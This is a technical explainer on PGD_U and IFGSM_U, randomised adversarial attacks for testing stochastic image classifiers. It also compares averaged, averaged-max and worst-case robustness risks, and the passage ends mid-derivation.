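# Randomised PGD and IFGSM attacks for testing stochastic classifiers

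## Gradient attacks and classifiers with random outputs

PGD_U and IFGSM_U test how a classifier behaves under small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Vidot, Viallard and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, adapting two older attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the iterated fast gradient sign method (IFGSM). Each older attack returns one altered input. The variants make many copies of that input, add a little uniform random noise to each, and return the whole set. Vidot and colleagues needed a set to find out how often a classifier errs when the harmful change is drawn from a probability distribution, whereas most earlier work had examined only whether any harmful change exists.

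### The budget and the ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and that the classifier nevertheless gets wrong. "Hardly notice" is difficult to compute with, so researchers put a limit on size in its place. Let $x$ be the original input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), $y$ its correct label, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation, meaning the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the pixels. The perturbation budget $b$ is the largest size that $\epsilon$ may have, and the allowed perturbations form the set

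$$B = \{\epsilon : \|\epsilon\| \le b\}.$$

The notation above follows Vidot and colleagues; most attack papers use $\epsilon$ for the budget itself. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the length of a list of numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Under it, each pixel can change by up to $b$ regardless of changes to the others, so the "ball" $B$ is a box. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Under this norm the ball is round, and a large change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others.

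Budgets in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms are not directly comparable. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values that usually run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1, and changing them all by that much gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows a change of only about 0.036 per pixel if spread evenly, but it also allows a single pixel to change from 0 to 1. Vidot and colleagues used both budgets in the final version of their experiments.

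### Following the gradient

An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to choose a direction in which to search the ball for a harmful perturbation. The loss $L(x, y)$ grows as the classifier's output for $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$, and its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Anyone with the model's architecture and weights (white-box access) can compute this gradient with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

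Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + b \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (0.8, −0.02, 0.3) and the budget is 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), so the middle pixel changes by the full 0.1 although it barely affects the loss. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the middle pixel doesn't reduce the change allowed to the others. If the loss were exactly linear, no other allowed perturbation would raise it further. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep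 Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method. With the same gradient and budget, it changes the pixels by about (0.094, −0.002, 0.035).

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such a crude step to linearity. Suppose a model multiplies each of $d$ pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each pixel by $b$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $b \cdot m \cdot d$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $b$. Random noise does not accumulate in this way, because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero. Their experiments supported this explanation. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, FGSM made one kind of neural network err on 89.4% of the attacked images. Training such a network on images with uniform noise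 left the error rate at 90.4%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Noise around the original image is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, which is a good reason for PGD_U and IFGSM_U to run a real attack first and add noise only afterwards.

FGSM trusts the gradient at $x$ all the way to the edge of the ball. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient at each:

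$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,b}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)) \right).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping function moves any pixel that is more than $b$ from its original value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues named this the basic iterative method. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the alternative name I-FGSM, and Vidot and colleagues write IFGSM. With pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and took the smaller of $b + 4$ and $1.25b$ steps. For a budget of 8, this means ten steps, enough to reach the edge of the ball. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the iterated attack beat FGSM at budgets below 48 and left the pictures more recognisable. Kurakin and colleagues also warned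 that, with any of these methods, the classifier may still label the altered image correctly.

The same three researchers soon reported another argument against single-step attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which Vidot and colleagues cite for IFGSM. A network trained on FGSM examples reached 76.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and between 86% and 89% on those attacked with FGSM. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the result is so predictable that the network had apparently learned to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared under the iterated attack.

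PGD took its now usual form a year later. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem, to find the $\epsilon$ in $B$ that makes the loss largest, and solved it approximately with

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+B}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)) \right),$$

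where $u$ is a random point of the ball $B$ and $\Pi_{x+B}$ is the projection onto the ball around $x$, meaning that it replaces a point outside the ball by the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_2$ budget the projection multiplies an overlong perturbation by $b / \|\epsilon\|_2$, which shortens it to length $b$ and keeps its direction, and the attacker will normally swap the sign for the length-normalised gradient as well. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection clips each pixel separately. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection in place of clipping as one of two differences between PGD and the basic iterative method. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, the two operations coincide, and only the other difference remains: PGD starts from $x$ plus uniform noise between $-b$ and $+b$, IFGSM from $x$ itself.

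The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The peaks they found were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Extra runs still lowered accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples to resist attack kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under a single PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

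This random start is different from the noise in PGD_U. The start can be as large as the whole budget, and the gradient steps then move the image away from it. PGD_U adds a small amount of noise after the last step, so the noise stays in the image given to the classifier.

### Classifiers that answer at random

Everything so far assumes a classifier that returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. A stochastic classifier need not. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write its output as $f(x, \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is a random quantity that the system draws afresh each time it runs. What $\Theta$ stands for depends on the design:

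- Random weights. A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed set, and draws a set from it for each run.
- Random changes to the input. Randomised smoothing adds random noise, typically Gaussian, to an image before an ordinary network classifies it.
- Random choice of model. A Gibbs classifier holds a collection of trained models, picks one according to fixed probabilities and returns that model's answer.

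One draw of $\Theta$ gives one random prediction. Many such systems do not stop there, but average the outputs over many draws and report the class with the highest average. The theory that Vidot and colleagues use, PAC-Bayes, gives statistical guarantees for weighted combinations of this sort. In their setting there are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and each member $h$ of the collection (a "voter") outputs a number between the two. The majority vote is

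$$H_Q(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left( \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\, h(x) \right),$$

the sign of the average output when $Q$ supplies the weights.

A majority vote can differ from the prediction that most of the models make. Suppose three models with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 output +0.2, +0.1 and −0.9. A Gibbs classifier, which picks one model at random according to the weights, predicts +1 with probability 0.8. The weighted average is 0.08 + 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.06, so the majority vote is always −1. An attack may therefore usually fool the single random prediction but not the vote, or the reverse, so a tester has to establish which one the deployed system returns.

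PAC-Bayes involves two sets of weights. The prior $P$ is fixed before anyone looks at the data used to compute the guarantee, and the posterior $Q$ is learned from those data. The prior can also be learned from other data, and Vidot and colleagues trained theirs on a separate set of images. They then attacked the prior to produce the perturbed images for their guarantees, which require a distribution of perturbations that does not depend on the posterior.

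The majority vote is mathematically deterministic, but its computed result is not always. One can add up the weighted outputs of a handful of models exactly, but not those of a continuous distribution over millions of network weights. Däubener and Fischer note that in practice one averages over a finite number of draws. A second run uses different draws and gives a slightly different average, so the label of an input close to the boundary between two classes may change between runs.

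*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing, misleading or random, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. With a randomised defence, an attacker who computes the gradient from a single draw gets a wrong estimate. Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the distribution of the model's randomness but not the draw the model will use on the attacked image. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws.

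### Two places where randomness can lie

Randomness in a test can come from the tester, who may draw the perturbation at random, or from the classifier, which may draw its weights, preprocessing or model at random. PGD_U and IFGSM_U randomise the perturbation. Vidot and colleagues define a perturbation distribution over the ball $B$ for each example, but a single run of IFGSM gives only one point. PGD's random start does give a distribution, but each draw requires a full run of the attack, whereas adding noise takes almost no computation. Neither procedure accounts for a classifier that changes between runs.

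| | One perturbation per example | Tester draws many perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier gives fixed outputs** | PGD or IFGSM against an ordinary network | PGD_U or IFGSM_U against an exactly computed majority vote |
| **Classifier draws its own randomness** | PGD against a Bayesian network | PGD_U or IFGSM_U against a Bayesian network |

If a classifier's outputs are fixed, a given noisy copy of an image either always fools it or never does, so the share of copies that fool it estimates a probability over the tester's noise alone. If the classifier draws new weights for each run, the same copy may fool it in one run and not in the next, and the share also reflects the randomness of the weights. The random weights also weaken the attack. Däubener and Fischer stress that the attacker computes the perturbation against one set of draws and the system classifies the result with another,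 so the perturbation may point in the wrong direction for the model that receives it.

Vidot and colleagues experimented with both random and deterministic classifiers. In the first version of the paper, the voters were neural networks with Gaussian random weights. They could not compute the vote over all possible weights, so for the guarantees they approximated it with a sample of networks. They produced the perturbed test images by drawing one network from the prior and attacking it, so the classifier's own randomness affected both the attack and the estimate. The final version replaced the networks with decision trees that send an input left or right at random at each branching point. Vidot and colleagues made each tree output its expected label over all the paths, so a weighted vote of the trees gives the same answer on every run. When a tester repeats PGD_U against that vote, only the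 attack's random start and the added noise can change the result.

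## Choosing what to measure: the average, the worst of n draws or the worst case

PGD_U produces $n$ perturbed copies of every image. The tester can count all the misclassified copies, or count the images with at least one misclassified copy, and the two figures can differ widely. Most robustness papers aim to measure a third quantity, the share of images for which some allowed perturbation could cause a misclassification.

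### Three risks and their estimates

Let $D$ be the distribution from which examples $(x, y)$ come, $\omega_{(x,y)}$ the perturbation distribution for an example, and $H$ a classifier with fixed outputs, such as an exactly computed majority vote. Vidot and colleagues define the averaged risk as the probability that $H$ errs on a random example after one random perturbation:

$$R(H) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D,\ \epsilon \sim \omega_{(x,y)}}\left( H(x+\epsilon) \ne y \right).$$

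They concede that this can be too optimistic, because a single draw may miss the perturbations that matter. So they add the averaged-max risk, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent draws fools the classifier:

$$A_n(H) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D,\ \epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n \sim \omega_{(x,y)}}\left( H(x+\epsilon_j) \ne y \text{ for some } j \right).$$

The worst-case risk replaces the draws with a search through the whole ball $B$ of allowed perturbations. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

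$$R^{\mathrm{ROB}}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\, \max_{\epsilon \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[ H(x+\epsilon) \ne y \right].$$

Nobody knows $D$, so a tester works with $m$ examples and, for the first two risks, $n$ perturbations of each, where $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the $j$-th perturbation of example $i$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ H(x_i+\epsilon_{ij}) \ne y_i \right], \qquad \hat A_n = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j \le n} \mathbf{1}\left[ H(x_i+\epsilon_{ij}) \ne y_i \right],$$

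$$\hat R^{\mathrm{ROB}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{\epsilon \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[ H(x_i+\epsilon) \ne y_i \right].$$

The average and the worst of $n$ draws take $mn$ runs of the classifier. Nobody can compute the worst case by trying every perturbation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 of those values, which makes more than $10^{1100}$ candidates per image. Verification methods can sometimes prove that none of the candidates succeeds, but as Vidot and colleagues note, they scale badly or overestimate the danger.

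Four invented images show how the three risks differ. The second column gives the probability that one random draw fools the classifier, and the others give each image's contribution to the risks.

| Image | One draw (averaged) | At least one of 100 draws (averaged-max) | Any allowed perturbation (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the ball fools the classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something does, but the distribution never produces it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
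| One draw in a hundred does | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Most draws do | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **Mean over the four** | **0.15** | **0.41** | **0.75** |

The second image is the awkward one. However many perturbations the tester draws, its entry under averaged-max stays at 0.

### Why the risks come in this order

In the table the risks rise from left to right, and Vidot and colleagues prove that they always do. For any $n \ge n' \ge 1$,

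$$R(H) \le A_{n'}(H) \le A_n(H) \le R^{\mathrm{ROB}}(H).$$

The proof looks at one example at a time. Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability that a single draw fools $H$ on that example.

1. With one draw, "at least one draw fools $H$" and "the draw fools $H$" are the same event. Hence $A_1 = R$.
2. The probability that all of $n$ independent draws fail to fool $H$ is $(1-p)^n$. Since $1-p$ is at most 1, multiplying by it again can't make the product larger, so $1-(1-p)^n$ never falls as $n$ grows. Averaging over the examples gives $R \le A_{n'} \le A_n$. How fast $A_n$ climbs depends on how $p$ varies between examples.
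3. If one of the draws fools $H$ and lies in $B$, then $B$ contains a perturbation that fools $H$, and the example counts fully towards the worst-case risk. Averaging again gives $A_n \le R^{\mathrm{ROB}}$.

By the same argument, the estimates $\hat A_{n'}$ and $\hat A_n$ on a fixed set of examples follow the same order if the $n'$ draws are among the $n$. If the two sets of draws are separate, the order can reverse by chance.

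Step 3 fails unless every perturbation lies within the budget, and the original settings of PGD_U do not ensure this. Vidot and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and then added noise of up to 0.01 to each pixel, so a pixel can end up 0.11 from its original value. For their $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the noise on 784 pixels has a typical length of about 0.16. Because the noise points in a random direction, it usually lengthens a perturbation of length 1 only to about 1.01, although 1.28 is possible. A tester can either project the noisy copies back into the ball or compare them with the worst case for a wider budget, 0.11 for $\ell_\infty$ or 1.28 for $\ell_2$.

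The ordering also depends on the worst-case risk being the true maximum over the ball. An attack such as PGD misses some of the perturbations that fool the classifier, so the error rate under PGD is only a lower estimate of $R^{\mathrm{ROB}}$. $A_n$, or even $R$, can exceed that estimate, and some of the results that Vidot and colleagues published break the ordering in this way.

### How far the average can fall below the worst case

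With an upper limit on the gap between $R$ and $R^{\mathrm{ROB}}$, a tester could use the average, which is easy to estimate, to bound the worst case. Vidot and colleagues derive such a limit from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

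Let $\Delta$ be the distribution of perturbed examples $(x+\epsilon, y)$ when $\epsilon$ is drawn from $\omega_{(x,y)}$, and $\Pi$ their distribution when the attacker always uses a worst-case perturbation $\epsilon^*(x,y)$. The event "$H$ errs" has probability $R$ under $\Delta$ and $R^{\mathrm{ROB}}$ under $\Pi$. By definition the two probabilities differ by no more than the distance, and therefore

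$$R^{\mathrm{ROB}}(H) - \mathrm{TV}(\Pi, \Delta) \le R(H).$$

Vidot and colleagues write the distance as the average of $\frac{1}{2}|\Pi/\Delta - 1|$ over draws from $\Delta$. That formula is correct only if $\Delta$ can produce everything that $\Pi$ can. If the two distributions don't overlap, the ratio is zero for every draw from $\Delta$, and the formula gives ½ when the distance is 1, so the inequality needs the general definition of the distance.

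A useful number is hard to get from the inequality. Computing the distance requires the worst-case perturbations, which nobody can find reliably, and the unknown density of natural images. On a finite test set, the result is usually uninformative anyway. $\Pi$ puts all its weight on one perturbed version of each image, while continuous noise has zero probability of landing on any given point, so the distance is 1 and the inequality reduces to $R \ge 0$.

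Under a right-or-wrong loss, every perturbation that fools $H$ is equally bad, so the attacker has some freedom in choosing $\epsilon^*$. If the attacker picks at random, following $\omega_{(x,y)}$, among the draws that succeed, the distance shrinks to exactly $R^{\mathrm{ROB}} - R$, its smallest possible value. This is also the gap that the tester wanted to bound.

The gap can be large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On images it had classified correctly, the network stayed correct for 97.2% of draws of uniform noise with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, was 0.00% with the same budget. On those images the averaged risk is about 0.03 and the worst-case risk about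 1, so the total variation distance is at least 0.97 for any choice of $\epsilon^*$.

The two risks can be close even when the distance is close to 1. PGD_U adds noise to a point that an attack has already found, and most of the noisy copies may fool the classifier just as that point did. $R$ can then be close to $R^{\mathrm{ROB}}$ even if the copies never coincide with the chosen worst-case point.

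### The case for averages

The averaged risk is also studied through probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier's prediction stays correct when random noise perturbs the input. For a single example, this probability is $1 - p(x,y)$. Published figures do not always equal one minus the averaged risk. Vidot and colleagues include images that the classifier gets wrong before perturbation, while many papers on probabilistic robustness exclude them, and some compare the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the original image instead of the correct label.

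Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defends measuring the average on practical grounds. In a benign environment nobody is searching for the worst perturbation, so a worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary. An engineer needs to know whether the risk stays below an acceptable threshold. For a system that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, the usual measure in safety engineering is the probability of failure per demand. Knowing only that an adversarial example exists does little to help estimate that probability. Zhao therefore links the worst case to security and the average to safety and reliability.

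Averages are also easier to estimate. Random sampling gives an estimate with a known margin of error for any classifier the tester can run, without access to its gradients. Very rare failures require many more draws, and a failure probability of one in a million takes millions. For such cases, Zhao lists methods based on multi-level splitting, which break the rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. For example, six stages, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, give an overall probability of one in a million, and the tester can estimate the probability of each stage from a modest sample.

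Sampling does not give the exact probability, though. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, call it generally intractable to compute directly and train on a lower bound instead. They state the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to the statement that the probability of an error is at most the average loss under the noise divided by the smallest loss at which an error can occur. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a wrong answer means that the correct class received a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 0.9.

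Their training method also gives less weight to the most damaging perturbations. If the method's scaling constant is 1 and two perturbed copies have losses of 1 and 3, the copy with the lower loss gets 88% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for someone who cares about typical noise, but it is the wrong priority for a defender who expects an attack.

Another argument for moving away from the worst case concerns its price. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, hold that a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy that a classifier loses when it trains against the worst case. They ask for robustness to most perturbations and count the examples on which more than a tolerated share $\rho$ of the noise succeeds:

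$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left( p(x,y) > \rho \right).$$

Limiting the share of examples whose risk under the noise exceeds a tolerance $\rho$ is more demanding than requiring a low average risk, which can mask a few very fragile images. If the average risk is $R$, that share is at most $R/\rho$, so an average of 0.001 still allows up to 10% of examples to exceed a tolerance of 0.01. Robey and colleagues show theoretically that, in the high-dimensional settings they analyse, this kind of robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data, whereas worst-case robustness does. Even with $\rho = 0$, however, the measure excludes perturbations that have probability zero under the noise, so it can still be lower than the worst-case risk.

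*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposed a sliding scale between the average and the worst case. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the scale uses a norm with a parameter $q$. For a right-or-wrong loss, each example contributes $p^{1/q}$, which gives the plain average at $q = 1$ and approaches 1 for any positive $p$ as $q$ grows. An example with $p = 0.01$ contributes 0.1 at $q = 2$ and 0.63 at $q = 10$. The latter is about what it contributes to the averaged-max risk with 100 draws. The number of draws is arguably easier to interpret than $q$, because it corresponds to something a tester or attacker does.

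### An adversary does not draw at random

All of these averages can understate the risk from a gradient attack. If the perturbations that fool a classifier fill a tiny part of the ball, random noise will almost never find them, but a gradient attack searches for them directly. Robey and colleagues give this rarity as a reason to tolerate such perturbations, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the gradient.

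The benchmark results support the objection. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise figures cover only the images that each network classifies correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack figures cover the whole test set.

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct under uniform noise of up to 0.03 | Correct under AutoAttack |
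|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The networks in the last two rows differ by half a percentage point under noise and 46 points under attack, so a tester who saw only the noise column would have almost no reason to prefer one to the other. Training on PGD examples improved both kinds of robustness, while training on noise improved only one, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training for probabilistic robustness may have limited practical use. But their table also shows that the PGD-trained network loses 11 points of accuracy on unperturbed images, which is a large loss if nobody ever attacks it.

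Even without an adversary, average robustness depends on the assumed noise distribution. When Wang and colleagues replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise, the probabilistic robustness of one CIFAR-100 network fell from 83.5% to 75.9%. Because engineers seldom know the true noise distribution of a camera or sensor, Wang and colleagues define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in an admissible set. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, including those that always produce the same perturbation, this equals worst-case robustness. With a narrower set, it lies between the worst case and the average under any one distribution in the set.

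To estimate it, they train a small neural network to produce the noise. The network sets the parameters of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted blend of several bell-shaped distributions. In the version in the next table these parameters depend on both the image and its label. Each draw from the mixture is enlarged to the size of the image and squeezed into the budget. During training the classifier stays frozen, and the mixture shifts towards perturbations that reduce the classifier's lead for the correct class. Wang and colleagues then draw fresh noise from the finished mixture for the test images and count the correct answers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they found:

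| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under learned noise | Correct under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

The learned noise reveals much more fragility than uniform noise, but far less than an attack. It is also not the worst noise in its own family, since a simpler mixture that depended only on the label lowered accuracy further at the largest budget, to 64.88%. The more flexible mixture could have imitated the simpler one, so its training must have stopped short of the minimum. The method is more conservative than a fixed choice of noise, but its result is still an upper estimate of the robustness that Wang and colleagues defined. They intend it for assessors who expect random disturbances of an unknown kind, not as an attack.

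PGD_U falls somewhere else, because an attack chooses the centre and chance adds the rest. The definition that fits this arrangement best comes from Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. Each example has a family $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of distributions. The adversary picks the most harmful one, and a random draw from it decides which input $z$ the classifier receives:

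$$\mathrm{DAL}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \Pr_{z \sim u}\left( H(z) \ne y \right) \right].$$

The distributional adversarial loss equals the averaged risk when each example has a single distribution, and the worst-case risk when each point of the ball has its own distribution that produces only that point. For PGD_U under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the natural family is the set of small boxes of noise, extending 0.01 in each direction, around the points of the ball. PGD_U tries only one box per example, so its averaged risk is a lower estimate of the distributional adversarial loss for that family.

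Estimating the loss in full means drawing from every distribution in the family. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, for an error of at most $\tau$, on the order of $(1/\tau^2)\log(1/\tau)$ draws from each distribution are enough, given enough examples and a class of classifiers of limited flexibility. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of distributions. They extend the result to infinite families that a limited number of representatives can approximate. This is little help with PGD_U, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image holds $10^{784}$ such boxes without overlap. An attack has to choose the box, so the quality of the estimate depends on the quality of the attack.

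Their framework makes better use of the total variation distance when a defence adds Gaussian noise to every input. The bound is then informative because the distributions of the noisy original image and its noisy attacked copy overlap. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack of $\ell_2$ length 0.25, the distance between them is only about 0.2, so a classifier that rarely errs on the noisy original can err at most 20 percentage points more often on the noisy attacked copy.

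### Which risk answers which question

| What the tester wants to know | Measure | What the tester has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| How often will noise of a known kind cause an error? | Averaged risk | The noise distribution, ideally from measurements of the real system |
| How often could it do so if the kind of noise is uncertain? | Highest averaged risk over a set of distributions | The set of plausible distributions |
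| How many inputs are fragile under such noise? | Share of examples with $p > \rho$ | The noise distribution and the tolerance $\rho$ |
| How often will at least one of $n$ random attempts succeed? | Averaged-max risk | The distribution and $n$ |
| What can an attacker do who can aim, but can't control the final noise? | Distributional adversarial loss | The distributions open to the attacker |
| Can any allowed change fool the classifier? | Worst-case risk | The budget |

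For a security test with PGD_U, the averaged-max risk is usually the more useful of the two figures. If the classifier is deterministic, a single copy that fools it and lies within the budget proves that an adversarial example exists, and $\hat A_n$ counts the images for which the test found such a copy. The tester should include the attack's noiseless result among the copies, since it may succeed where all the noisy ones fail. If the classifier is stochastic, some of the failures may be its own chance errors, so the count is weaker evidence of adversarial examples.

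The averaged risk under PGD_U is better suited to the narrower question of whether an attack survives a small disturbance, such as slight sensor noise after the attacker has altered the image. If 95 of 100 disturbed copies of the image still fool the classifier, the attacker does not need much precision. If only three do, the attack depends on nearly exact pixel values, which an attacker who controls the input directly can still supply.

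## Running PGD_U and IFGSM_U step by step

PGD_U and IFGSM_U differ only in their starting points. In the pseudocode below, $\epsilon'$ is the perturbation the attack finds and $\eta_j$ is the noise in the $j$-th copy.

```
Given:  image x with correct label y
        f, the model to attack;  H, the classifier to test
        budget b, number of steps T, step size alpha,
        noise half-width s, number of copies n

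1. Start    IFGSM_U:  z = x
            PGD_U:    z = x + a random point of the ball of radius b
2. Attack   Repeat T times:
              g = gradient with respect to z of the loss of f at (z, y)
              l-infinity budget:  z = z + alpha * sign(g)
              l2 budget:          z = z + alpha * g / length(g)
              move z to the nearest point of the ball around x,
              then clip each pixel to the valid range
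3. Keep     eps' = z - x
4. Noise    For j = 1, ..., n:
              draw eta_j, each pixel uniform between -s and +s
              z_j = x + eps' + eta_j
              (optional: project and clip z_j as in step 2)
              error_j = 1 if H(z_j) differs from y, otherwise 0
5. Return   error_1, ..., error_n
```

The mean of the returned values is the image's contribution to the averaged risk, and their maximum is its contribution to the averaged-max risk. The attack needs $T$ gradient computations, while the noisy copies need only $n$ forward passes (ordinary runs of the classifier).

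*Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the method's inventors, presents this sampling as a relaxation of the worst-case search. The relaxation is slight in practice, because all the samples lie close to a point that a search has already found.

### The published settings

Vidot and colleagues changed most of the settings between the first version of their paper, posted in February 2021, and the final version, posted that October.

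| Setting | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Neural networks with random weights | Decision trees |
| Model attacked for the evaluation | One network drawn from the prior | The prior's majority vote |
| Budget $b$ | 0.1 and 0.3 ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 ($\ell_2$) and 0.1 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| Steps | 100 of size 0.008 | 20 of size $b/20$ |
| Total length of the steps | 0.8 | $b$ |
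| Noise per pixel | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| $n$ in testing | 50 | 100 |
| $n$ in training | 1 | 1 |

One noisy copy is enough in training because the model trains on each image many times. Vidot and colleagues attack the image again and draw new noise on every pass, so over 100 passes an image receives 100 perturbations, each computed against the current model. A test happens once, so all the copies have to come from a single attack.

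### Which model to attack

During training, the attack follows the gradient of the current model. For evaluation, Vidot and colleagues attack the prior vote, as their guarantees require, and then test the posterior vote on the perturbed inputs.

A tester who doesn't need such a guarantee should attack the classifier that will be in use. A perturbation computed for one model usually does less harm to another, and an attacker with white-box access would have no reason to accept that loss. Suppose both models are linear, and weights making up 10% of the tested model's total absolute weight have the opposite sign in the model used to compute the attack. An $\ell_\infty$ attack then moves the corresponding pixels in the wrong direction, so it does 90% − 10% = 80% of the damage it could have done.

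The attacked model may also have to differ from the tested one because a majority vote ends in a sign function, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. The attack therefore has to use the average score before the sign is applied. Vidot and colleagues also tested voters that output only −1 or +1, and for the attack they removed the sign function from each voter too. This gives a usable gradient, but for a slightly different classifier. Take again the three voters with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, whose smooth outputs of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.9 average −0.06. If the correct label is +1, an attack that led to these outputs would seem to have succeeded. With the signs restored, the average is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.6 and the vote is still correct. The test in step 4 must therefore use the real classifier, with every sign function in place.

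Because the weights are random, an implementation also has to specify which draw to attack. In the first version, the text describes drawing a network, attacking it and then training that same network on the result, but the pseudocode puts the attack before the draw, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two orders. Attacking after the draw will generally give the stronger perturbation, because the attack then uses the gradient of the same network that is trained on the result.

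### The loss

The final version names no loss for the attack. With two classes this matters less than one might expect. Write $f(x)$ for the vote's average score and $m = y f(x)$ for the margin, which is positive when the vote is correct. The usual losses are decreasing functions $\phi(m)$ of the margin, and the chain rule gives

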